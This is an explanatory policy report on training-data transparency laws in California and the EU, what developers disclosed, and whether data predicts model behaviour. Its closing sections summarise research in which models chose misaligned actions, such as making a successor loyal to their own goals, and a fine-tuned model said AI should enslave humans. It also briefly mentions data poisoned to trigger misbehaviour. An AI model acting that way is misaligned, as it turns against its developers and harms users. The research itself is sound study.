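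They propose much more than a list in any case:

- Legislators would extend existing laws on personal information, child sexual abuse material and classified documents to cover what goes into a model.
- Developers would use software to filter harmful material out of their datasets, since people cannot review billions of items by hand.
- Developers would document their datasets in a standard way, with datasheets or data cards and a record of where each part came from.
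- Researchers would develop a test that measures a model together with its data.

The test would plot how fluent a model is at a task against how often it is correct. A model that answers a question about Saturn's rings with "rock, water" is not yet fluent. Gupta and colleagues suspect that a small model mainly needs more parameters until it becomes fluent, after which better data helps it more. If the test showed that a model was becoming good at something dangerous, its developer could make the model smaller or remove the data responsible. The researchers were still developing the test in 2024 and reported no results from it.

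These proposals would bring back much of the risk judgement and testing that disclosure is supposed to avoid. To filter a dataset, someone has to judge which information is too dangerous for a model to learn. To remove data after a worrying test, a developer has to test for dangerous capabilities, which safety laws also require. Gupta and colleagues claim at one point that governments could manage without new regulatory frameworks, but in their conclusion they recommend expanding rules on models to focus "additionally" on data, which is an argument for both kinds of rule.

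### What later models showed

Later models have confirmed their doubts about size. One is o1-mini, the small OpenAI model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics. Another is QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom requested after his veto, lists it among the notable frontier models of March 2025. QwQ-32B has about 32 billion parameters, so it would need an implausible amount of training data to reach 10^26 operations.

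The complaint that the American threshold covered nobody is out of date, since outside estimates have put some later models above 10^26. The danger that SB 53's supporters worried about has not mainly come from small models with special datasets. The first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity was GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable general-purpose models. This pattern may not hold generally, because the drug-design system that generated potential chemical weapons in 2022 was a specialised system of the kind Gupta and colleagues had in mind.

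The growing importance of reinforcement learning also complicates their claim about data. A developer could accurately describe the problems it used in reinforcement learning without revealing what the model learned to do. Gupta and colleagues assumed that powerful models cannot reason without having memorised a good deal of information, and said their analysis would need revisiting if this changed. The assumption has held so far, because reinforcement learning still starts with a model pretrained on an enormous amount of text. But that text explains less of the difference between models than it did in 2024.

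### Having both

People who want both kinds of rule argue that each addresses harms the other would miss. The results of a biological weapons test don't help a photographer whose pictures a company copied. Hugging Face could not have prepared for the break-in by reading a list of the websites in the agents' training data. Both can be useful, for example when someone plants documents on the internet to make a model misbehave in response to a certain phrase. Records of the data may show how the documents got in, but only a test of the model can show whether they had any effect.

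Data rules can also serve the same purpose as safety obligations. In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) observe that researchers and regulators had mostly treated data as a source of direct harm to consumers and creators, through privacy breaches, copyright infringement and discrimination. They argue that governing data could also help address the risks of frontier models, a possibility they think people have neglected. On this view, even a legislator worried only about catastrophes has a reason to care about data.

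The California experts agreed that data belonged in the same programme as safety. Bommasani and colleagues listed several subjects on which companies should disclose more, including how they acquire data, how they manage risks, how they protect their models from theft and how they test them before release. Data acquisition covers whether a company collected material from the internet, licensed it or paid people to produce it. They gave four reasons for wanting to know:

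- competition, because one developer might have an exclusive licence to important data;
- safety, because a dataset might contain child sexual abuse material;
- security, because an attacker might have poisoned the data;
- copyright, because the owners might not have consented.

Supporters of training-data transparency drew on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 large developers on how much they disclosed. The average score was 32 per cent for data sources, 47 per cent for model risks and 31 per cent for measures to reduce those risks. The lowest average, 15 per cent, was for how people used the models and with what effects. The index measured only disclosure, so a company could score well by describing poor practices in detail. Companies disclosed about as little about their precautions as about their data, so the scores give no obvious reason to legislate on one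 and not the other.

Bommasani and colleagues thought more visibility into data acquisition would help, even though they knew that California had already passed AB 2013 and that the EU required a public summary. They described their principles as a package and did not endorse any particular bill. They also warned that transparency is often not enough without some way to verify what companies disclose. Napolitano and Reddie, two of Gupta's co-authors, reviewed the draft, though that does not mean they agreed with it.

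SB 53, which built on their report, took up safety practices, security and testing, but added nothing to AB 2013 on data.

### Who signed the EU's code

The EU's Code of Practice covers different duties in separate chapters, so it offers some evidence of which ones companies find easier to accept. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every developer of a general-purpose AI model, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few whose models pose systemic risk. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. The Commission had listed 28 in April, but the companies that dropped off were all small.

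Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In its July 2025 announcement, quoted in Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. It must still meet the act's transparency and copyright duties by other means. xAI has also challenged AB 2013 in court.

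Meta signed none of the three chapters. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. In July 2026, PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* reported that Meta was signing a separate EU code on AI-generated content.

The European Commission lists no large developer as accepting the transparency and copyright chapters but refusing the safety chapter. The list cannot show what small companies think of the safety chapter, because the Commission's *General FAQ* makes that chapter optional for companies without systemic-risk models.

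xAI's choice is the reverse of what one would expect if data rules were clearly the lighter burden. But it is one company's choice, and its stated complaint was mainly about copyright. The code's copyright chapter asks for a policy on complying with the law, which is a different matter from describing a dataset. The public training-data summary is a duty under the act itself, so a company has to publish one whether or not it signs the code. Signing does not prove much either. When Blankvoort and colleagues looked in early 2026, they found no proper summary from OpenAI or Google, both of which had signed all three chapters.

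### Whether a government has to choose

Anyone who wants data disclosure instead of safety obligations needs to explain why a government could not have both. The usual explanation is that political effort and enforcement staff are limited. Legislators have time for only a few AI laws, companies lobby against each one, and a regulator that spends a month on a company's biological tests cannot spend it on the company's data. Gebru and her co-authors made a similar complaint about public attention in 2023.

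Disclosure has an advantage when regulators are short of staff, because once a company has published good information, copyright holders can sue and researchers can do studies without using the regulator's resources. But someone still has to make the company publish. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that large developers ignored the EU's requirement because the Commission could not yet enforce it.

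A shortage of regulatory staff could also be a reason to put safety first. A novelist with evidence can go to court without a regulator's help, but no member of the public can inspect an unreleased model or find out whether its developer ignored a warning. The regulator might therefore do the most good by concentrating on work nobody else can do. It can also save effort on routine checks. The European Commission plans to focus on whether signatories follow the code, which is simpler than working out what the act requires of each company.

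There is less evidence that legislators have to choose between transparency rules and safety obligations. The EU put both in one act. California's Legislature passed AB 2013 and SB 1047 in the same session, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for reasons unrelated to the effort spent on AB 2013. A legislature with less interest in regulating AI might pass only one law. It would then have to weigh giving people the information they need to enforce their existing rights against addressing dangers that only the developer is in a position to find.

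## What the training-data laws require and what developers have disclosed

California's AB 2013 lists twelve items that a developer's training-data summary must cover and lets the developer choose the wording, while the EU provides a form to fill in.

### The twelve items in AB 2013

AB 2013's requirements, now section 3111 of the California Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. They cover free and paid services, including systems released since the start of 2022. A developer must also post documentation before releasing a substantial modification of a system.

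Three kinds of system are exempt: those whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, those whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace, and those developed for national security, military or defence purposes that only federal bodies can use.

Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether the law covers a business that modifies someone else's model. The law firm Goodwin (2026) thinks it may, for example if the business fine-tunes the model. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) read the final amendments as confining the duty to the original developer. The text seems to support Goodwin's reading, because it requires documentation for substantial modifications. But the documentation need only cover data "used by the developer", so a business that fine-tuned a model would presumably describe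 only the data it used for fine-tuning.

The table sets the twelve items beside the answers in OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*.

| What the developer must cover | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers; no owners named |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help its systems understand language and the world |
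| Number of data points, which may be a range | Trillions of tokens |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain | Some may be under copyright; some is in the public domain |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | No direct answer, apart from the mention of partners |
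| Whether they include personal information | Some may |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information (data about groups of consumers) | Some may |
| Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy, and steps to reduce personal information |
| When the developer collected the data | Since about 2018, and still collecting |
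| When it first used the datasets | 2021 |
| Whether it used synthetic data | Yes |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names a dataset in its statement. OpenAI's statement covers all its systems in fewer than 300 words, while Anthropic's is longer and goes through the items in order. According to Goodwin, Anthropic also says that it collects public web pages with a general-purpose crawler (a program that visits websites and copies their contents), that personal information is only "incidentally" present, and that it does not use aggregate consumer information to identify or target anyone.

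Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising and YouTube to Gemini. Shen and colleagues quote Google as saying that it uses copyright-protected material "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law". Readers can't tell from this whether Google paid for a licence to use a particular book or believed it didn't need one.

One aim of AB 2013 was to let consumers compare competing systems, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). In these three statements, however, each company discloses that its data may include copyrighted work, personal information and aggregate consumer information, so consumers can't distinguish between the companies on these points.

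### How "a description" became "a high-level summary"

California's original bill, introduced in January 2024, would have required "a description of each dataset" and covered all AI systems, not just generative ones. It listed fewer items than the final law. Developers would have had to give each dataset's source or owner, define its categories of data, say when it was collected and when it was first and last used, and state whether they had bought it, licensed it or found it in the public domain. They would also have had to disclose any use of synthetic data.

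Shen and colleagues report that early revisions made the list longer, adding personal information, changes to the data and statistics about it. Business opponents then objected that the requirements were vague and technically difficult and would expose trade secrets. In response, legislators replaced "a description" with "a high-level summary", let developers give the number of data points in general ranges, and added exemptions. Opponents also wanted the law to apply only to high-risk systems, but legislators limited it to generative AI instead.

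The move from "each dataset" to "the datasets" mattered as much as the better-known change. The original wording would have required a company that trained on a thousand datasets, one of them a collection of pirated novels, to describe that collection and name its source. The final wording lets the company describe all thousand together, as OpenAI did with its own. The final law covers more subjects than the first draft but requires much less information about each.

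Supporters also kept adding purposes for disclosure, and a short summary was unlikely to serve them all. The Assembly's privacy committee wanted Californians to make informed purchases. The judiciary committee hoped that disclosure would reduce bias and false answers and ease disputes over privacy and copyright. The California Labor Federation wanted workers to know more about the systems that might assess their performance.

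AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to come through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private citizens can also sue under that law, but only if they lost money because of the violation, and they can win only an injunction or restitution. A copyright owner would have to show that the failure to disclose harmed her, which is harder than showing that the copying harmed her.

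### The EU's form

The EU AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" public summary of the content used to train a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which it describes as a "common minimal baseline". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's release, shows how one company filled in the form.

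In the first part, which covers general information, the developer identifies itself and the model, and states when the model reached the EU market and whether it is based on an earlier one. For each type of content, the developer describes the material and chooses one of three size ranges. The ranges are divided at 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens for text, 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and for video. OpenAI chose the largest range for all four types. The developer also describes the languages in the data and gives the date of the latest material, which for Astra was no later than 6 August 2026.

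The second part covers six sources of data:

- **Public datasets.** The developer lists the large ones and describes the rest. OpenAI named only Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.
- **Private datasets from other organisations.** The developer states whether it has licences from copyright holders, and names other private datasets only if they are already publicly known. On licences, OpenAI ticked neither "yes" nor "no" but "other", and explained that its partnerships may include access to archives.
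- **Crawled websites.** The developer names its crawlers and explains how they behave, when they collected data, what they collected and which domain names were most relevant. OpenAI named its crawler, GPTBot, and gave the period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026.
- **User data.** OpenAI had used conversations from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, subject to users' privacy settings.
- **Synthetic data.** The developer names the models that generated it. OpenAI listed GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, as well as unnamed specialised models.
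- **Anything else.** OpenAI had worked with experienced professionals to create examples of office work.

In the third part, the developer explains how it respects copyright holders' opt-outs and removes illegal content. OpenAI wrote that its web crawler, GPTBot, is designed to obey robots.txt, a file where a website's owner lists what crawlers should not access.

This is considerably more than OpenAI disclosed in California. The dates also differ. In the California statement, OpenAI dated its first data collection to about 2018, but the European document gives a date of 2013. OpenAI did not exist in 2013, so that date may refer to pages that others had archived, but neither document explains the difference.

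The size ranges are too broad to be much use. The top range for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, so Qwen3-8B, with 36 trillion, would fall in the same range as a model trained on a third as much. Nobody could tell from the range whether a model had passed a compute threshold. Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed its own version of the form, wanted precise figures. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it complained that the Commission had kept the think tank's categories of data but required less detail.

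The form's field for domain names is probably the most useful one to copyright holders. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes it as a duty to list the websites that supplied the most data. According to MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, developers were confused about the scope of this duty, which involves listing the top 10 per cent. OpenAI listed no websites for Astra. It gave categories instead, writing that the most relevant domains included academic and patent repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, also gives categories in this field, referring to websites "across educational, government, legal, and research sectors".

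The duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Revera's *EU Introduces Mandatory Template for the Public Summary for AI models* puts the maximum fine for failing to publish at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

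The United Kingdom has no equivalent law. More than 10,000 people signed Phelan's parliamentary petition *Protect creators' rights*, which asked for a legal duty to disclose the copyrighted works used in training. In its reply of 27 August 2026, the government agreed that transparency can help copyright holders assert their rights, but did not promise a law. It had found that creative industries supported more transparency but that people disagreed about what developers should disclose. It is reviewing best practice on disclosing training inputs as part of a wider review of creators' control over their work, and will then decide whether a legal duty makes sense.

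### What appeared once the EU could fine companies

The leading companies changed little in the first months after the duty began. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the rules took effect, and Google released Gemini 3 that November, each with only a very brief description of the training data. Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) notes that Stanford researchers ranked training data among the most opaque aspects of AI systems in the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index.

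By March 2026, the leading developers had still not published any completed forms. Blankvoort and colleagues assessed five summaries. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss open model, was the best, with straight A's, and only the summary for Microsoft's Phi failed.

The summaries appeared shortly before 2 August 2026, when enforcement powers, including fines, took effect. Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 2 July, about eight months after the model's release. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are dated 29 July and 30 July respectively, and Google's summary for its open model Gemma 4 is dated 31 July. The legal duty itself hadn't changed, so the timing is strong evidence that the prospect of enforcement made the companies publish.

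The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, which hosts Blankvoort and colleagues' assessments, has counted the published and missing summaries. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) appeared on 7 August. By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. The two lists cover different models, but developers had published summaries for roughly two thirds of the models in each. The models without one included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. In August AIAL had found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax, but by December Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had also published some.

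AIAL grades each summary for transparency and for how useful it is to readers:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

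These are the opinions of researchers who campaign for fuller disclosure, and the Commission may be more lenient. But their criticisms are specific and easy to check. In August they found that no developer had named the websites it crawled. Most developers mentioned Common Crawl without saying which version they used, although its operators periodically publish new versions containing different pages. Some wrote that they "may" filter out illegal content, so it is unclear whether they did. The summaries were also hard to find, and AIAL found some only by accident.

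xAI and Meta refused to sign the transparency chapter of the EU's code, yet their grades are about the same as those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which signed it. On this evidence, signing made little difference to the quality of a summary.

In August 2026 the Commission sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which fits better with the press coverage that week. Such requests come before any formal proceedings. It is harder to say whether a vague summary can satisfy the law, and the grades suggest that this will matter for most of the large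 developers.

### A novelist's question

Suppose a novelist wants to know whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on her book.

OpenAI's California statement tells her that its data may include copyrighted work. She could have guessed that.

The European summary gives her a little more information. She can search Common Crawl for a pirated copy of her novel, though she won't know which version of the archive OpenAI used. If she finds nothing, OpenAI could still have got the book from a document-sharing site or a private dataset. She also learns the name of OpenAI's crawler, so she can block it from her website. Blocking it won't affect copies on other websites or models that OpenAI has already trained.

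Membership access would answer her question directly. Shen and colleagues place it in the middle of a range of options. AB 2013 and the EU form require only descriptions of the data and of how the developer obtained it. A developer could also go further than membership access and let outsiders examine some or all of the data. Partial access helps outsiders judge whether a dataset represents the population fairly, but it is a poor way to find one book. If OpenAI released a random one in every 1,000 documents, and her novel were a single document in the dataset, she would have a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing it.

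Shen and colleagues found no policy that required membership access. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) proposed something close to it. As introduced in February 2025, the bill would have let copyright owners sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever was greater, if a developer failed to tell them which of their works it had used. At a hearing that December, a lawyer for OpenAI urged legislators not to require such disclosures and to focus instead on harmful uses such as deepfakes, as Wu reported in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025).

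Even a yes-or-no answer can mislead. A simple search looks for matching runs of words, so it could miss a translation, a paraphrase or a copy full of scanning errors. It could also match a review that quotes a single page. The novelist would need to know what OpenAI counted as her book before she could rely on a "no".

She would also have to trust the answer, because she can't check it by questioning the model. If Astra recites a chapter, that suggests OpenAI trained on it, but Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which models reproduced passages word for word by piecing together fragments, without having trained on those exact sequences. OpenAI may also have trained on a chapter that Astra can't recite, since a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it.

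A fuller test compares the probabilities the model assigns to her text and to similar text it was not trained on. An unusually high probability for her text suggests that the developer trained on her book. This test works best when someone already has a particular text to check, and is much less useful for finding datasets that a developer left off its list.

Shen and colleagues describe the difference in terms of precision and recall:

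precision = listed data that the developer used ÷ all listed data

recall = listed data that the developer used ÷ all data that the developer used

If a company trained on 100 datasets and truthfully lists 40, the list has 100 per cent precision but only 40 per cent recall. Outsiders may be able to confirm that the company used those 40, but they don't know which other datasets to test for.

The novelist might learn more by suing. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case that began in 2023, a US district court allowed data owners to inspect the company's training data, which is more access than either transparency law gives them. But a lawsuit is expensive, and she would have to file it before she knew whether she had a case.

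### Three gaps

Shen and colleagues think that data transparency laws fail at three points. The first is specification, meaning that a law requires information that does not serve its aims. The novelist's case is one example. Another is a person who wants to know whether a company trained on his personal information, since both laws require developers to disclose only whether the data includes any personal information. A description of the dataset also may not show how fair the resulting model is, because a company can train on an unrepresentative dataset and correct for it by giving more weight to some examples.

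The second gap is enforcement. Supporters of data transparency often compare it to nutrition labels on food, but Shen and colleagues point out that this comparison is less encouraging than it sounds. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced standardised labels in 1973. When it tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped verifying labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Consumers cannot sue over a false label under federal law, though competitors can.

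This evidence is old and comes from one country, and Shen and colleagues note that Mexico seems to enforce its labels more strictly. Still, regulators with scientists on their staff struggled with juice, even though a laboratory can measure its vitamins. California's attorney general will probably find training data harder, because nobody outside the company can measure what went into a model.

Copyright suits give companies another financial reason to keep their disclosures vague, because a precise disclosure can be used as evidence against them. Suppose that naming a dataset would make a company one percentage point more likely to lose a $100 million case. The expected cost would be $1 million, as much as 400 penalties under California's Unfair Competition Law.

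The EU's fines could change this calculation. A company with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million, so a 1 per cent chance of the maximum fine has an expected cost of €6 million. But the fines give a company a reason to name its datasets only if the Commission treats a vague summary as a violation. WilmerHale reports that the Commission does not plan to audit the content itself, so the Commission is more likely to notice an empty field than a false answer.

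Companies may feel less pressure to be vague about their training data if the courts settle whether they can train on copyrighted work without permission. PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* describes the courts as divided. If they decide that training is lawful, companies will risk less by naming their sources, but the disclosures will also be less useful to copyright holders.

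The third gap is impact. Disclosure changes a company's behaviour only if readers understand it, can switch to another company, and enough of them do. Americans who take out a home loan may face 50 different disclosure forms, and Shen and colleagues argue that these have not stopped predatory lending. Customers of AI companies also have little choice, because nearly every developer trains on as much of the internet as it can.

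Companies may also respond by disclosing too much. After the United States required food companies to declare sesame, more products listed it, because declaring an allergen unnecessarily was less risky than omitting it. The same logic applies to the statements AI companies published in California. A company that writes that its data "may" include copyrighted or personal material avoids the charge of concealing it but tells readers almost nothing.

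There is little sign so far that either law has changed what companies train on. The EU law has changed what they publish, which is a precondition for any further effect.

### Repairing the laws

Orr doubts that more detailed lists would be enough. A list can show what is in a dataset but not why the developer included it, and he thinks people cannot challenge the decision without knowing the reasons. For example, companies do not explain how their crawlers decide which pages to visit first. Research on crawlers suggests these choices can favour older, well-connected English-language websites, often those of institutions. Documentation written afterwards also tends to make improvised decisions look planned.

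This is a good criticism of disclosure as a remedy for bias, since someone who wants a fairer dataset needs to know how the developer built the current one. It applies much less to copyright, because the novelist only needs to know whether OpenAI chose her book, not why.

Shen and colleagues first propose that each law pursue a clear goal and require the information that serves it. They would make one agency responsible for enforcement, give it enough money and expertise, and set penalties in proportion to the violation. Companies would file in a standard format on a single website, writing mainly for journalists, researchers and non-profits who can explain the disclosures to everyone else.

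The EU already has a standard form, an enforcer and substantial fines. A central website would be cheap to add and would save researchers from having to search for summaries. California has none of these and would need to amend AB 2013 to get most of them.

Shen and colleagues also want better ways to check disclosures. An author or publisher could plant a unique sentence in a text before putting it online, then test whether a model recognises it. A developer could make a cryptographic record of its dataset before training and later prove that it had used nothing else. But such a record depends on exact copies, so changing a single word produces a different result. These methods would help more with future models than with models already trained.

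Membership access would help the novelist most, without requiring developers to publish their whole datasets. But Shen and colleagues warn that it would be costly and might reveal how a company trains its models. xAI raises a similar objection about trade secrets in its lawsuit against AB 2013, although that law requires far less disclosure.

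## Whether training data shows how a model will behave

A government that relied on data disclosure instead of safety obligations would have to learn what a model might do from the same documents the novelist wanted to use to find out what a company had taken. Training data certainly affects how a model behaves, but it is less clear whether someone could predict that behavior before testing the model, either from a description of the data or from the data itself.

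### Removing dangerous text

The clearest evidence that data matters comes from experiments that train similar models with and without a particular subject in the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms, which was about 8.4 per cent of documents in the main stage of pretraining. Their strictest filter removed every flagged document. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

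The researchers measured the results with a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46 per cent without that knowledge by always choosing the longest answer, and the researchers had trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50 per cent. They therefore made stricter versions of the test, including one in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge or reasoning.

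Researchers at Anthropic found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the model's score on dangerous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent. They reported this as a 33 per cent reduction, because they counted only the part of the score above chance:

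(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7, or about 33 per cent.

Even the unfiltered model did little better than guessing, so the experiment says little about a model that knows the subject well.

One of their failures is more relevant to disclosure. They tested several ways of detecting dangerous documents on artificial examples, and the best scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But when they added this detector to their filter as a second step, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the artificial examples did not resemble real documents enough. A company that truthfully disclosed this filter and its score of 0.96 would have given readers false reassurance.

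Filters also vary greatly in strength. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. When they removed individual tokens instead, it did only as well as one trained with less than a 7,000th. Two developers could therefore both report filtering out medical text even if one filter was, by this measure, more than 200 times as strong as the other.

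### Gaps that are smaller than they look

A model can learn a subject from very little text. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from the occasional French phrases in them. A summary could reasonably have listed the data's language as English, and its readers would have had no reason to expect the model to know any French. Gupta and colleagues worried that a model could also derive dangerous knowledge from harmless textbooks. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is still an open question whether this happens in practice with filtered data.

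Removing a subject from the training data may also make less difference than expected. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of from text. Biologists use such models to predict what a mutation will do to a protein, which could help someone design a more dangerous virus. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

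The filter worked better on larger models, and it clearly weakened the largest model's predictions about viral mutations on average. But most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses, and the filter made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza. Someone who knew only that the developer had left out all viral proteins would probably have expected worse predictions for influenza too.

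The missing knowledge is also cheap to put back if the weights are public. Further training on the missing proteins restored the largest model's performance for $47 to $79 of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues had better results with text. Their filtered models withstood further training on up to 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred training steps. The filtering was more than ten times as durable as the best methods applied after pretraining, but 305 million tokens is only about 0.06 per cent of the models' original training data. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of the computation at about $50. Suitable text may be harder to get than computing time, since the public questions and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

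Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made it much harder for a model to relearn medicine by changing how it was trained. They filtered out medical text and, at intervals during pretraining, also adjusted the model to make it worse at medicine. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If a developer used medical articles for those adjustments, an accurate list of its training data would presumably include them, and readers might conclude that the model knew a lot about medicine.

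### Stories about AI

These experiments concern a model's knowledge. Safety laws also concern how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its developer. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour as an AI assistant depends on the text about AI in its training data.

Researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each and varied only the material about AI systems. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations. The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, a model designing its successor can make the new model loyal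 either to the developers' goals or to the current model's own goals.

| Training data | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Added stories of AI behaving badly | 51% |
| Added stories of AI behaving well | 9% |

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the first and third results are close to chance. The drop to 9 per cent is much more impressive. The rate also fell from 40 to 6 per cent on a separate set of questions for which the researchers had written no stories, so the model had not just memorised the right answers. The stories of bad behaviour made no difference on that set.

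All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories made misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. This is good evidence that pretraining data can affect a model's tendencies even after post-training.

However, the model trained on stories of bad behaviour also ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train away bad behaviour that a model has clearly learned to represent. When they added such stories late in training instead of throughout, the harm could persist after post-training. An outsider would therefore need to know when in training the developer used the stories, as well as what they contained. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the date they first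 used their datasets, but not the stage of training.

These were small models answering simple questions, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. They also did not use the kind of reinforcement learning now common at the leading companies, so nobody knows how much of the effect would remain after it.

O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why removing data works well in some cases and badly in others. Precise facts, such as how to alter a virus, come from a small number of documents, so a developer can keep a model from learning them by removing those documents. A tendency such as being rude or helping with crimes does not depend on precise facts, and a model may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. If the hypothesis is right, training data is a better guide to which facts a model can supply than to how it will behave.

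### Small datasets with large effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exercises. In each one, a user asked for help and the answer was code with a security flaw, without warning or comment. As the researchers expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, doing so more than 80 per cent of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband consider hiring a killer. About 20 per cent of its answers to a chosen set of questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

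The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers mattered more than the code. A summary that described the dataset as 6,000 synthetic programming exercises would fit both versions.

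The effect also varied by model, from almost absent in weaker models to about 50 per cent of answers in the newer GPT-4.1. So even someone who had read all 6,000 exercises and seen their effect on one model could not have been sure how another would respond to them.

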